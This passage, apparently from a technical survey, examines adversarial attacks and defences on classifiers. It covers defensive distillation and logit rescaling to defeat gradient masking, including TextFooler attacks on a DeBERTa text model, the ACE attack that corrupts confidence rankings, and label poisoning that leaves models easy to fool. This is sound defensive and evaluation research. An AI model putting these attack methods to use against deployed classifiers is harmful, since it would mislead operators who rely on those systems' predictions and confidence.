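Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed a defence based on temperature in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). Their reasoning was that large gradients help an attacker, since a small perturbation then changes the output a lot, so Papernot and colleagues set out to make the gradients smaller. Ordinary distillation trains a small network to imitate a larger one. Defensive distillation uses two networks of the same size, in four steps that *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) lists:

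1. Train a first network, the teacher, with the softmax at a high temperature T.
2. Run the teacher on the training examples at the same temperature and record its probabilities.
3. Train a second network to reproduce those probabilities, again at temperature T.
4. Classify new inputs with the second network at a temperature of 1.

Defensive distillation looked excellent in early tests. In *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016), Papernot and McDaniel attacked a network that reads handwritten digits, using the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step in the direction of the gradient's sign. The attack succeeded 88.03% of the time against the ordinary network and less than 1.5% of the time against one distilled at a temperature of 100.

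This result comes from the change in temperature between training and use. A network trained at a temperature of 100 needs logits about 100 times as large to produce the same confidence. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) explains that the logits keep their size when the temperature returns to 1. A gap between logits that would have been 5 is therefore 500, as in the last row of the table above.

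An attacker can undo the effect by shrinking the logits again. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes the correction as dividing the logits by T before computing the gradients. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), Carlini and Wagner shrank the logits and made two other minor changes to a standard attack. The modified attack made the network misclassify 96.4% of the digits as a class they chose, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. They concluded that distilled networks were no more resistant to attacks of this kind than unprotected ones. Papernot and McDaniel acknowledged in *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) that attackers could now evade the defence, and proposed a new variant.

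### Raising confidence after training

Lowering the temperature of a finished model has the same effect with much less work. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, trained the language model DeBERTa to classify film reviews from the Rotten Tomatoes dataset as positive or negative. They attacked it with TextFooler, a program that estimates how much each word affects the prediction and replaces the influential ones. Lowering the temperature raised the model's average confidence from 97.08% to 99.98% and tripled its accuracy under attack, while its accuracy on unaltered reviews stayed at 88.96%.

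| Model | Accuracy on unaltered reviews | Accuracy under TextFooler | The same, after the attacker recalibrates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 88.96% | 17.82% | 17.80% |
| Confidence pushed up after training | 88.96% | 54.35% | 17.82% |
| Confidence pushed down after training | 88.96% | 20.98% | 21.89% |
| Gradient normalization in training | 88.56% | 47.22% | 18.79% |
| DDi adversarial training | 87.90% | 56.54% | 18.36% |

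The model in the second row cannot be more robust than the baseline, because the two make the same decision on every possible review. To show this, Raina and colleagues acted as the attacker. They recalibrated a copy of the model by temperature scaling on a labelled validation set, just as a developer would, then ran TextFooler on the copy and submitted the altered reviews to the original model. Its accuracy fell to 17.82%, so the entire gain had come from the attack's failure to find adversarial examples.

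TextFooler does not compute gradients. It ranks words by how much the output changes when each is removed, but overconfidence disrupted this ranking too. Raina and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.29 between TextFooler's word importance rankings for the baseline and overconfident models. With only two classes, changing the temperature should not alter the ranking in exact arithmetic, so much of the disruption probably comes from rounding, which makes the effects of many words indistinguishable.

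Pushing confidence down to almost exactly 50% had a smaller effect, and ordinary recalibration did not remove it. Raina and colleagues then searched for the temperature at which the attack worked best, which brought accuracy back to 17.82%. This search requires many similar queries, which an operator might notice, while ordinary recalibration needs only the model's outputs on unaltered inputs.

Developers can also create this illusion by accident. Gradient normalization, which rescales the gradient to the same length at every training step, raised DeBERTa's average confidence to 99.96%. DDi, an adversarial training method from computer vision, includes this step. Before recalibration, DDi had 56.54% accuracy under TextFooler, compared with 22.36% for adding adversarial examples to the training data. After recalibration, DDi's accuracy fell to 18.36%, while the simpler method's stayed at 22.36%.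 Recalibration barely changed the accuracy of a model trained with PGD, an adversarial training method without gradient normalization, from 19.92% to 19.90%.

### A new temperature for every query

Dashtbani and colleagues deliberately use the same effect to defend against query attacks. Their system multiplies the logits by a new random number m for each query, which amounts to a random temperature of 1/m. The predicted class never changes, but an attacker who sees a score fall after altering an image cannot tell whether the alteration or the new m caused it.

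They tested the defence on Square, an attack that adds random square patterns to an image and keeps the ones that lower the score of the true class. With up to 10,000 queries per image, Square had a 100% success rate against an undefended image classifier. Drawing m from the range 0.5 to 10 reduced this to 59.85%, and a range of 0.5 to 1,000 reduced it to 43.05%. Calibration got worse, with the average gap between confidence and accuracy rising from 2.7 percentage points to 4.0 and 4.5 respectively.

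The defence is a real obstacle for one type of attacker, but it does not move the class boundary. Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge that it has little effect on attackers who use only the predicted label, and that an attacker could average out the randomness by repeating queries. In a test with at most 1,000 attack steps, averaging ten answers per step raised Square's success rate from 40.48% to 55.48% for the narrow range of m, but only from 36.34% to 42.53% for the wide one.

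An attacker may have a better countermeasure than averaging, though. The system returns the scaled logits, so if there are at least three classes, the attacker could track the ratio of one gap between logits to another, which doesn't depend on m.

### Training at a higher temperature

Temperature during training, by contrast, changes what the model learns. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification* (Xuan, Yang and Li, 2025) shows that the gradients for the weights contain a factor of 1/T, so a higher temperature acts partly like a lower learning rate. It also spreads each update more evenly over the wrong classes, while a low temperature concentrates it on the wrong class with the highest probability. A higher temperature can improve ordinary accuracy. ResNet-50, an image network, correctly classified 95.41% of test images from the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset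 after training at a temperature of 10, compared with 94.26% at 1.

The evidence on robustness is harder to interpret. Raina and colleagues trained DeBERTa at a temperature of 200, with gradient normalization, and measured 56.62% accuracy under the TextFooler attack. Recalibration reduced this to 26.83%. The same training at a temperature of 1 gave 18.79% after recalibration, so the apparent gain of 38 percentage points shrank to 8. The remaining gain came with a 1-point loss in accuracy on unaltered reviews and varied considerably between training runs, with a standard deviation of 4.57 points.

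The gain also depended on the dataset. On AGNews, a collection of news articles in four categories, a training temperature of 20 lowered accuracy under TextFooler from 29.46% to 23.50%. When Raina and colleagues used only about a tenth of the training articles, the same temperature raised it from 32.33% to 38.33%. They suggest that high temperatures help by pushing the logits of different classes further apart, so an attacker must change them more to alter the prediction. But if all the logits grow by the same factor, each altered word also changes them by that factor, and the attack is no harder. Any real gain must come from a change in the class boundaries, which Raina and colleagues leave for future work to explain.

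Xuan and colleagues report a far larger effect on images. They trained ResNet-50 at various temperatures, then reset the temperature to 1 and let each attack change every pixel by up to 8/255 of its range. PGD-20 is PGD with 20 steps. Carlini and Wagner's C&W attack normally works by closing the gap between two logits instead of raising the loss.

| Training temperature | Unaltered images | Under PGD-20 | Under C&W |
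|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.26% | 0% | 19.19% |
| 10 | 95.41% | 0.56% | 39.79% |
| 30 | 95.26% | 91.09% | 43.35% |
| 100 | 95.05% | 94.29% | 37.32% |

Xuan and colleagues argue that the PGD-20 results reflect the models' true sensitivity because they raised the temperature only in training, so "attack gradients are not attenuated". This is true of the factor 1/T, but the gradients also depend on the size of the logits. Training at a temperature of 100 and attacking at 1 repeats the last two steps of defensive distillation and should enlarge the logits in the same way. Later in the paper, they describe the gradients of models trained at high temperatures as small and give this as one reason for the models' robustness.

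Rounding could explain why accuracy under PGD-20 jumps from 0.56% to 91.09% between training temperatures of 10 and 30. If each network learns a logit gap of 5 times its training temperature, the gap is 50 at a temperature of 10. A 32-bit number can represent e^(−50), so PGD can still use the gradient's sign. At a temperature of 30, the gap is 150 and e^(−150) rounds to zero, so the sign is lost. This is a conjecture, because the actual gaps may differ. Dividing the logits of the network trained at 30 by 30 and running PGD again would test it.

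PGD missed many adversarial examples that C&W found. At a training temperature of 100, at least 57% of the test images withstood PGD-20 but not C&W, although both attacks had the same limit. The network's robust accuracy is therefore at most 37.32%.

Even that figure may be much too high. The network trained at a temperature of 10 classified 39.79% of images correctly under C&W, but only 0.56% under PGD-20. C&W thus overstated that network's robustness by at least 39 percentage points, and it could overstate the robustness of the network trained at 100 by as much. Results for a pretrained transformer, another type of network, add to the doubt. Raising its training temperature from 1 to 10 increased its accuracy from 0% to 89.07% under PGD-20, but only from 31.69% to 31.89% under C&W.

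Xuan and colleagues also offer an explanation that does not rely on small gradients. In models trained at high temperatures, an image's internal representation is about equally far from every wrong class. An untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong answer, is pulled towards all the wrong classes at once and makes little progress. They concede that the models do not withstand targeted attacks, which aim for one chosen class. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) identifies the same weakness in defensive distillation. This weakness also undermines the claim of robustness to untargeted attacks, because an attacker who wants any wrong answer can aim for each of the nine wrong classes in turn.

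For the same reason, Xuan and colleagues set aside the difference of logits ratio (DLR), a loss used in the standard set of attacks called AutoAttack:

DLR = −(z_true − z_wrong) / (z_first − z_third)

Here z_wrong is the largest logit among the wrong classes, and z_first and z_third are the largest and third-largest logits overall. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves the ratio unchanged, so large logits cannot make its gradient vanish. Xuan and colleagues argue that DLR is not untargeted, because it automatically selects one wrong class as its target, but an attacker can use it either way.

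Their paper reports no results from AutoAttack or from an attack on rescaled logits. The closest test is by Raina and colleagues, who worked on text and found that recalibration removed about four fifths of the apparent gain. Xuan and colleagues also combined a higher temperature with adversarial training. At a temperature of 70, accuracy under PGD-20 rose from 42.63% to 49.16%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 85.67% to 84.28%. This smaller improvement is more plausible, but it needs the same checks.

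### Checks that expose gradient masking

The easiest check is to rescale the logits. An evaluator fits a temperature on held-out data, runs the attack on the rescaled model, and tests the resulting adversarial examples on the original. Raina and colleagues recommend this as a minimum for every robustness evaluation. A fitted temperature failed on their underconfident model, so trying a range of temperatures and keeping the lowest accuracy is safer.

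Evaluators can also use an attack with a loss, such as DLR, that does not depend on the scale of the logits, and target each wrong class separately. When they run several attacks, they should count an input as robust only if it withstands all of them, because the strongest attack on one model may be the weakest on another. For example, PGD-20 was stronger than C&W against the network trained at a temperature of 10 but far weaker against the one trained at 100.

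Inspecting the gradients can also reveal a failed attack. If they are exactly zero for many inputs, the attack had no gradient to follow on those inputs. Another test is to raise the limit on perturbation size. Once the limit is large enough to turn any photograph into any other, a working attack should succeed every time, so if the model still classifies most images correctly, that is evidence that the attack is broken.

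Transfer attacks and label-only query attacks avoid the problem because they do not need the target's gradients or scores. If one of them succeeds where a white-box attack fails, the gradients are probably masked. But label-only attacks can take thousands of queries, while the best score-based attacks take dozens. A failed transfer attack is also only weak evidence of robustness. When Raina and colleagues tested the DDi model on adversarial reviews that TextFooler had built against the baseline, its accuracy was 52.47%, close to the illusory 56.54% and far from the 18.36% measured after recalibration.

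## Label smoothing, abstention and telling right answers from wrong

Changing the temperature alters a classifier's confidence but not its predictions. Confidence matters more when an operator uses it to decide which predictions to trust. For example, a hospital might act on a diagnostic model's confident answers and send the other cases to a doctor. Researchers call this abstention, or selective classification, and it works only if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong. Label smoothing, a popular way to lower confidence during training, often weakens that tendency.

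### Coverage and risk

A classifier that can abstain computes an uncertainty for each input, usually 1 minus its confidence, and declines to answer when the uncertainty exceeds a limit. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and risk is the error rate on those answers. The table below gives both for the weapon filter at a decision threshold of 0.5, starting with its most confident predictions.

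| Photographs answered | Lowest confidence accepted | Coverage | Wrong answers | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, I, J | 0.90 | 40% | none | 0% |
| The same, plus C and H | 0.80 | 60% | C | 17% |
| The same, plus D and G | 0.69 | 80% | C, G | 25% |
| The same, plus E | 0.60 | 90% | C, E, G | 33% |
| All ten | 0.55 | 100% | C, E, G | 30% |

Plotting risk against coverage gives the risk–coverage curve. The area under it is the average risk over all levels of coverage. A stricter limit usually lowers the risk, but not always. The filter is least confident about photograph F, which it classifies correctly, so abstaining on F alone raises the risk from 30% to 33%.

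Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare classifiers' actual curves with the curve of an ideal ranking, in which every right answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one. The weapon filter gets seven of the ten photographs right, so with an ideal ranking it could answer 70% of the photographs without error, but with its actual ranking it can answer only 40%.

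An operator who can price an abstention can calculate the best limit. Suppose an error costs 1, an abstention costs c, and an answer is right with probability p. Answering has an expected cost of 1 − p, so the classifier should answer when

p ≥ 1 − c

This is Chow's rule. If sending a photograph to a reviewer is a tenth as bad as an error, the filter should answer only when it is at least 90% likely to be right, as it is for A, B, I and J. The rule applies when a missed weapon and a false alarm are equally bad. If they aren't, the operator has to compare the expected losses from flagging, passing and abstaining.

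Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* that nobody knows the true probability p, so the classifier's confidence has to be used instead. Applying Chow's rule directly therefore requires good calibration. An operator can also choose the limit from a measured risk–coverage curve, which depends only on how confidence ranks the answers.

### A finite target for the logits

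With ordinary labels, the target for the true class is 1, which a softmax can approach but never reach. The loss keeps falling as the true class's logit rises further above the others, so training always favors a larger gap.

With label smoothing, the loss is lowest at a finite gap between the true class's logit and each of the others. With ten classes and a smoothing level α of 0.1, the target probability is 0.91 for the true class and 0.01 for each of the others. The loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match these targets. The ratio of two softmax probabilities is e raised to the difference between their logits, so the ideal gap is ln(0.91/0.01), or about 4.5. Widening the gap to 10 would raise the smoothed loss from 0.50 to 0.90.

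Label smoothing makes a model less confident. Since neural networks are usually overconfident, this often improves calibration, and often accuracy too. The best amount of smoothing depends on the task. *How Much Noise Can BERT Handle?* (2026) reports tests of smoothing amounts (α) between 0 and 0.2 on a language model that rates the difficulty of sentences. A value of 0.1 worked best, no smoothing left the model overconfident, and values of 0.15 or more made its predictions worse.

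### Fewer errors overall, more confident errors

Xia and colleagues tested how smoothing affects abstention by training versions of three networks that differed only in α. They trained ResNet-50 and the small vision transformer ViT-S-16 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained DeepLabV3+ to assign a class to every pixel of street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset. They left out training methods that blend labels in other ways because these would have confounded the comparison.

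Smoothing slightly lowered the risk at high coverage. But as coverage fell, the smoothed networks soon had higher risk than the unsmoothed ones, and stronger smoothing made this worse. When Xia and colleagues set a risk limit of 1%, the smoothed ImageNet networks could answer for almost none of the images. In one street scene, the smoothed and unsmoothed networks both mistook part of a sidewalk for road, but only the smoothed one was extremely confident.

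The damage was greater on unfamiliar images. Xia and colleagues mixed 40,000 ImageNet photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same classes and looked at the 10% of images each network was most confident about.

| Smoothing α | ResNet-50: errors in the 9,088 most confident answers | ViT-S-16: errors in the 9,088 most confident answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 168 (1.8%) | 125 (1.4%) |
| 0.1 | 470 (5.2%) | 260 (2.9%) |
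| 0.2 | 774 (8.5%) | 357 (3.9%) |
| 0.3 | 905 (10.0%) | 548 (6.0%) |

Smaller experiments on film reviews and tabular data found an effect in the same direction. It was weaker on tabular data, where the networks made so few errors that the curves are imprecise.

Label smoothing is so common in ImageNet training that some papers don't mention using it. Xia and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why earlier surveys found that some highly accurate published classifiers were poor at abstaining.

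### Why likely-correct answers lose more confidence

Label smoothing harms abstention because networks fit some inputs better than others. If a network fitted the smoothed targets perfectly, its confidence would be (1 − α) times the true probability of being right, plus α/K, where α is the amount of smoothing and K is the number of classes. Its confidence would be lower than before, but it would rank inputs in the same order, so abstention would work just as well.

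Take one input, and let q_k be the true probability of class k and p_k the network's probability. Averaged over the labels the input could have, the slope of the ordinary loss (cross-entropy) with respect to the logit of class k is

p_k − q_k

Smoothing replaces q_k with (1 − α)q_k + α/K, so the slope becomes

p_k − (1 − α)q_k − α/K

Subtracting the first slope from the second leaves α(q_k − 1/K). Training moves each logit against its slope, so a positive difference means an extra push down. For the predicted class, q_k is the probability that the prediction is right, or 1 − P_error. The extra push down on the top logit is therefore

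α(1 − P_error − 1/K)

Suppose a network with ten classes is equally confident about two inputs, but its answer is 95% likely to be right on the first and 30% likely on the second. With α = 0.1, label smoothing's extra downward push on the top logit is 0.085 for the first input and 0.02 for the second, so it reduces confidence more in the answer that is more likely to be right.

This derivation describes training examples, while abstention concerns new inputs. A network that classifies nearly all its training examples correctly receives about the same extra push on each of them, so the algebra alone doesn't prove that the imbalance carries over to new inputs. The experiments suggest that it does. Among new images with the same confidence, the smoothed ResNet-50's top logits were higher when it was wrong than when it was right, while the unsmoothed network's were about the same in both cases.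 The sketches, which the networks fitted less well than the photographs, also made up a growing share of ResNet-50's confident errors, from 74 of 168 without smoothing to 647 of 905 at α = 0.3.

### Logit normalization

The higher top logits on wrong answers offer a way to repair the ranking. Logit normalization, which Cattelan and Silva introduced in 2024, replaces the confidence with a different score after training. It subtracts the average logit from every logit and then computes

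score = z_max / (|z_1|^r + … + |z_K|^r)^(1/r)

where z_max is the largest of the resulting logits. The developer picks the exponent r that gives the lowest average risk on labelled validation data. The predicted class stays the same. Temperature scaling divides the logits of every input by the same number, but here the divisor differs from input to input, so the ranking can change much more.

For example, suppose a network with 1,000 classes gives one photograph logits of 10 and 8 for its top two classes and another a single high logit of 8.62, with every other logit at 0. Both photographs have a softmax confidence of 0.85. With r = 5, the best value for one of the smoothed networks, the first scores 0.94 and the second 1.00. The photograph with the higher top logit now ranks lower, which is the correction a smoothed network needs.

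In Xia and colleagues' tests, normalization removed most of the damage. It brought the smoothed ViT-S-16 and DeepLabV3+ close to their unsmoothed counterparts at low coverage and kept any accuracy gain at full coverage. It made little difference to unsmoothed networks, whose top logits contain little extra information about errors. It also failed on some images, including a street scene in which a large misclassified area remained among the most confident predictions.

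### Other ways to lower confidence

Label smoothing is one of several training methods that reduce overconfidence. Mixup blends two training images and their labels in the same proportions, so a blend might be 70% cat and 30% dog. Tests in *On Mixup Training* (2019) indicate that blending the labels, rather than the images, improves calibration. The benefit disappeared when each blend kept only the label of its larger component. Focal loss multiplies the usual loss, −ln p, by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability of the true class and γ is a positive setting. *Can Calibration Improve Sample Prioritization?* (2022) explains that the extra factor encourages lower probabilities on correct predictions. Another method penalizes large network outputs.

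Zhu and colleagues compared these methods on CIFAR-10 and its 100-class version, CIFAR-100. The table averages their results over three networks. The AUC here is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence.

| Training method | AUC, CIFAR-10 | Average risk, CIFAR-10 | AUC, CIFAR-100 | Average risk, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.921 | 0.66% | 0.865 | 6.7% |
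| Focal loss | 0.919 | 0.74% | 0.861 | 7.0% |
| Mixup | 0.890 | 1.04% | 0.861 | 6.6% |
| Output penalty | 0.892 | 1.09% | 0.845 | 8.7% |
| Label smoothing | 0.826 | 2.11% | 0.849 | 7.9% |

Label smoothing tripled the average risk on CIFAR-10. Focal loss did little harm to the ranking and improved calibration. On CIFAR-100, it cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 15.0 to 5.7 percentage points for one network and from 8.0 to 1.4 for another. Mixup slightly reduced the average risk on CIFAR-100 without improving the ranking, so the gain must have come from fewer errors.

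Zhu and colleagues argue that these methods lower confidence across the whole training set and so erase information about which examples are hard. Calibration measures don't detect this loss, because they compare average confidence with average accuracy.

Adjusting confidence after training avoids most of this harm but does little to improve abstention. When Zhu and colleagues fitted a temperature on held-out data, the AUC fell slightly for every network on both datasets. Even the temperature that worked best on the test data raised the AUC by no more than 0.003.

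Rabanser and Papernot reached a similar conclusion with three networks on CIFAR-100. Temperature scaling improved calibration but barely moved the risk–coverage curve towards the ideal. Averaging the outputs of five independently trained networks, called a deep ensemble, helped most because it changes which answers rank above others, but it takes five times as much computation. Rabanser and Papernot caution that mixup and focal loss change accuracy and ranking at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate.

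### Attacks that change only the confidence

Abstention gives an attacker a new target. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes an attack called ACE that leaves every predicted class unchanged. ACE changes each pixel slightly in the direction that lowers confidence if the classifier is right about the image, or raises it if the classifier is wrong. Whenever a change would alter the predicted class, ACE halves the change and tries again, up to 15 times.

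Galil and El-Yaniv give the example of a lender that approves loans only when its model is confident that the borrower will repay. An attacker could make the model most confident about the borrowers it has misjudged without changing any of its predictions, so an operator who monitors only accuracy would see nothing unusual.

ACE needs only tiny changes to the images because it only has to reorder them by confidence, without pushing any across a class boundary. Even one wrong answer that moves above a right one in that order does some damage. The table shows the average risk on ImageNet under white-box attack, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

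| Largest change per pixel | EfficientNet-B0 | EfficientNet-B0, adversarially trained | ResNet-50 | Ensemble of ten ResNet-50s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 6.9% | 7.3% | 7.0% | 6.3% |
| 0.00005 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 8.6% | 6.9% |
| 0.0005 | 29.2% | 14.5% | 26.9% | 13.4% |
| 0.005 | 55.3% | 57.0% | 55.5% | 51.1% |

At the largest limit, the ordinary EfficientNet-B0 was wrong on almost all of the 20% of answers it was most confident in, although its overall accuracy was still 77.67%. Adversarial training and the ensemble halved the risk at a limit of 0.0005 but gave little or no protection at 0.005. The adversarial training used AdvProp, a method meant mainly to improve ordinary accuracy, so this result is weak evidence about networks trained to withstand strong attacks.

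Some of these changes are too small to be practical. An ordinary image file stores brightness in steps of about 0.004, so someone who can only submit such files cannot make changes of 0.0005. A black-box test with a limit of 0.05 is more realistic. Galil and El-Yaniv built the altered images using ten substitute networks and checked only the target's predicted class. The average risk for EfficientNet-B0 rose from 6.9% to 30.1%, with a typical change of 0.029 per pixel.

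Building abstention into the network does not prevent the attack. SelectiveNet trains a separate output, together with the classifier, to determine whether the network answers. On CIFAR-10, one version misclassified 0.67% of the images it accepted. A white-box attack on the softmax confidence, with a limit of 0.005, raised this to 8.29% at the same coverage. Attacking the separate output directly raised it to 7.72%.

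An important weakness of ACE is that the attacker must know which predictions are wrong. A second accurate model can help the attacker make a good guess, and some attackers don't need to know. The lender's attacker, for instance, could raise confidence in every approval. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) also considers an attacker who makes the classifier unsure about everything so that people stop relying on it, and classes this as an attack on the system's availability. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) describes an attack that makes a classifier confident about inputs that belong to none of its classes.

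*Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) warns that even when a defence limits how far an attacker can move each confidence score, calibration can fail if many scores shift within those limits. Attacks designed only to change the predicted class can also make uncertainty an unreliable sign of error, as *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (2020) found for Dirichlet-based networks, which output a distribution over possible class probabilities.

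### Where abstention helps

Abstention can still make evasion harder. The earlier attack on the linear weapon filter got photograph D past a threshold of 0.5 by lowering its probability to 0.33. If the filter refers every photograph with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 to a reviewer, D is referred too. To get D through without review, the attacker would have to change each pixel by about 0.033, compared with 0.016 without abstention.

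The protection depends on how far a photograph is from the edge of the referral band. Photograph G, a weapon with a probability of 0.31, goes to a reviewer, but a change of 0.001 per pixel would take it below 0.3 and let it through. An attacker with a limit of 0.03 could also push harmless photographs such as H and I into the band and waste the reviewers' time. The operator can widen the band to catch more attacks, but reviewers then have more work even when nobody is attacking.

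Unfamiliar inputs are a problem even without an attacker. Rabanser and Papernot found that as test images became less like the training images, risk–coverage curves moved further from the ideal, so abstention removed fewer errors. Zhu and colleagues explain that softmax confidence is low for inputs between two known classes but can be high for inputs far from both. Scores designed to detect inputs from unknown classes address this problem, but they tend to be worse at finding ordinary mistakes. For a network on CIFAR-10, one such score, ODIN, reduced the AUC for detecting ordinary mistakes from 0.90 to 0.79.

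A model that abstains can also seem better at telling right labels from wrong ones than it is. *AutoRefine* (2026) describes tests in which the language model Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed pass/fail labels for computer code and set aside those it distrusted. The researchers had deliberately flipped a quarter of the labels. On 127 tasks, the model's review cut the share of wrong labels from 25.2% to 14.0%. However, the model set aside 20 of the 27 genuine failures along with 19 of the 21 passes mislabelled as failures, so a rule that dropped every "fail" label would have done as well. It was more selective on a second set of 185 code changes, where it set aside 13 of the 24 passes mislabelled as failures and only 16 of the 73 genuine failures. Its prompt had told it to favour keeping good code, and across both sets it let through bad code that looked good, keeping 29 of the 33 failures mislabelled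 as passes.

Abstention can also distort tests of a defence. *Robust Privacy* (2026) studies a classifier that may abstain when its answer isn't stable under random noise. The paper's tests of privacy attacks required the classifier always to return a label, because otherwise an attack could fail just because it received no answer. For the same reason, an abstaining classifier's accuracy under attack means little unless the developer also reports coverage, both under attack and on unaltered inputs.

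## Fitting noisy labels and sensitivity to small perturbations

The common claim that an overfitted classifier is easier to fool is partly right. A model that fits wrong or noisy labels can become far more sensitive to small changes in its input, even if its accuracy on ordinary test data barely drops. Fitting correct labels just as closely need not have this effect.

### Overfitting that test accuracy does not reveal

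*Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that deep networks can reach nearly perfect training accuracy even when a substantial share of the labels are random. Some models that fit noisy labels exactly still predict well on new data, though statisticians long expected such models to do badly. Researchers call this benign overfitting.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that the weapon filter is right about every photograph in the world except the mislabelled ones in its training set, for which it repeats the wrong label. It fits all its training labels, yet its test accuracy is perfect as long as the test set contains none of the mislabelled photographs.

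The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports that deep networks tend to memorize noisy labels and generalize worse as a result. The theory of benign overfitting has gaps. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) points out that almost all of the theory for neural networks assumes inputs with far more dimensions than there are training examples. Even for linear classifiers, researchers have paid much less attention to noisy labels than to clean ones, according to *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification* (2025).

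### Wrong labels and adversarial error

*How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) proves that a model can overfit benignly and still be easy to attack. The paper measures adversarial error, which is 100% minus robust accuracy.

Suppose the inputs fall into k equally common clusters, each with a radius of ρ and members of only one class, and that a share η of the training labels is flipped at random. With probability at least 1 − δ, every cluster contains a mislabelled training example if the number of examples is at least

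(k / η) × ln(k / δ)

For 100 clusters, 1% wrong labels and δ = 5%, this is about 76,000 examples. Any two points in a cluster are at most 2ρ apart, so an attacker with a limit of 2ρ can move any input onto a mislabelled example, where a model that fits all its training labels gives the wrong answer. The adversarial error is then 100% for any such model, including the extreme weapon filter, despite its perfect test accuracy.

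Sanyal and colleagues tested the prediction on an artificial task made from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They took one image of a 0 and one of a 1, and created 4,000 training examples by adding random noise to the pixels of one or the other. They then flipped some of the labels and trained a network with four fully connected layers, aiming for zero training error. They attacked the network with 400 steps of PGD, which could change each pixel by up to 64/255, or about 0.25.

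With little pixel noise, the examples of each digit were nearly identical, so the network could not fit the wrong labels, and its test error and adversarial error both stayed low. More pixel noise made the examples distinguishable, and the network fitted every label, including the wrong ones. Test error then rose with the share of wrong labels, and adversarial error rose much more. At a pixel noise variance of 1, test error stayed close to zero over a range of label noise levels while adversarial error jumped.

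The cluster argument cannot fully explain this jump. With a noise variance of 1, two examples of the same digit differ by about 1.1 per pixel on average, so an attacker who can change each pixel by only 0.25 cannot reach a mislabelled example. Moving part of the way towards one must have been enough. When Sanyal and colleagues plotted the network's internal representations, most of the successful adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training examples of the opposite class. Far fewer adversarial examples succeeded early in training, when the network had learned the two digits but had not yet fitted the wrong labels, which may be one reason stopping early can help.

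The pattern was similar on the full MNIST dataset, where they trained a network with four convolutional layers for 60 epochs. As they gave random labels to more training images, adversarial error rose sharply, while ordinary test error rose much more slowly.

Adversarial training made a network fit fewer wrong labels in an experiment by Sanyal and colleagues. They gave random labels to 9,000 (15%) of the 60,000 MNIST training images. An ordinary network fitted every label, while an adversarially trained one failed to fit 997, 994 of them randomized. About a tenth of the random labels would be right by chance, so the adversarially trained network must still have fitted roughly 7,000 wrong ones. The result therefore supports only a partial link between robustness and leaving noise unfitted.

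Real datasets contain wrong labels too. Sanyal and colleagues found some in MNIST and CIFAR-10, and adversarially trained networks failed to fit them. These networks also failed to fit some correctly labelled but unusual images, because a rare kind of cat looks much like a labelling mistake. Sanyal and colleagues think this partly explains why adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy. In their CIFAR-10 tests, even weak adversarial training reduced test accuracy from 95.25% to 92.77%.

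They also warn that an attacker could add wrong labels to a training dataset to make the resulting models vulnerable, and that test accuracy might not reveal the damage.

### How fitted noise inflates the weights

Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, show how a small perturbation can exploit fitted noise without reaching any training example. They study linear regression, in which a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of the input's features. Let e be the model's error on an unaltered input, w the Euclidean norm of its weights and a the attacker's limit in the same norm. The most damaging perturbation changes each feature in proportion to its weight, which shifts the prediction by a × w. If the attacker pushes the prediction further in the direction in which it is already wrong, the squared error becomes

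(|e| + a × w)²

With e = 0.1 and a = 0.5, the worst squared error is 0.36 for a model with a weight norm of 1 and 26 for a model with a weight norm of 10. Both models have a squared error of 0.01 on the unaltered input, so ordinary testing would not distinguish them.

Fitting noise raises the weight norm. For example, suppose each input has one useful feature, with a variance of 1 and a true weight of 1, and a million irrelevant features whose variances add up to 0.1. There are 1,000 training examples, and their labels include random noise with a variance of 0.01. Since there are more features than examples, many sets of weights fit every label exactly. Gradient descent starting from zero weights finds the set with the smallest norm, called the minimum-norm fit.

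This fit uses the useful feature to predict the true value and the irrelevant features to reproduce the noise. Each training example has its own random pattern of irrelevant features, so the model can correct each prediction almost independently. The squared norm of the weights on the irrelevant features is approximately

(examples × noise variance) / (total variance of the irrelevant features) = (1,000 × 0.01) / 0.1 = 100

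The weight norm is therefore about 10. On a new input, the contributions of the irrelevant features mostly cancel and add only about 0.00001 to the average squared error. An attacker can perturb the input so that these contributions add up instead. When the perturbation is limited to 0.5, the average worst-case squared error is about 25, compared with 0.25 for a model that uses only the true weight.

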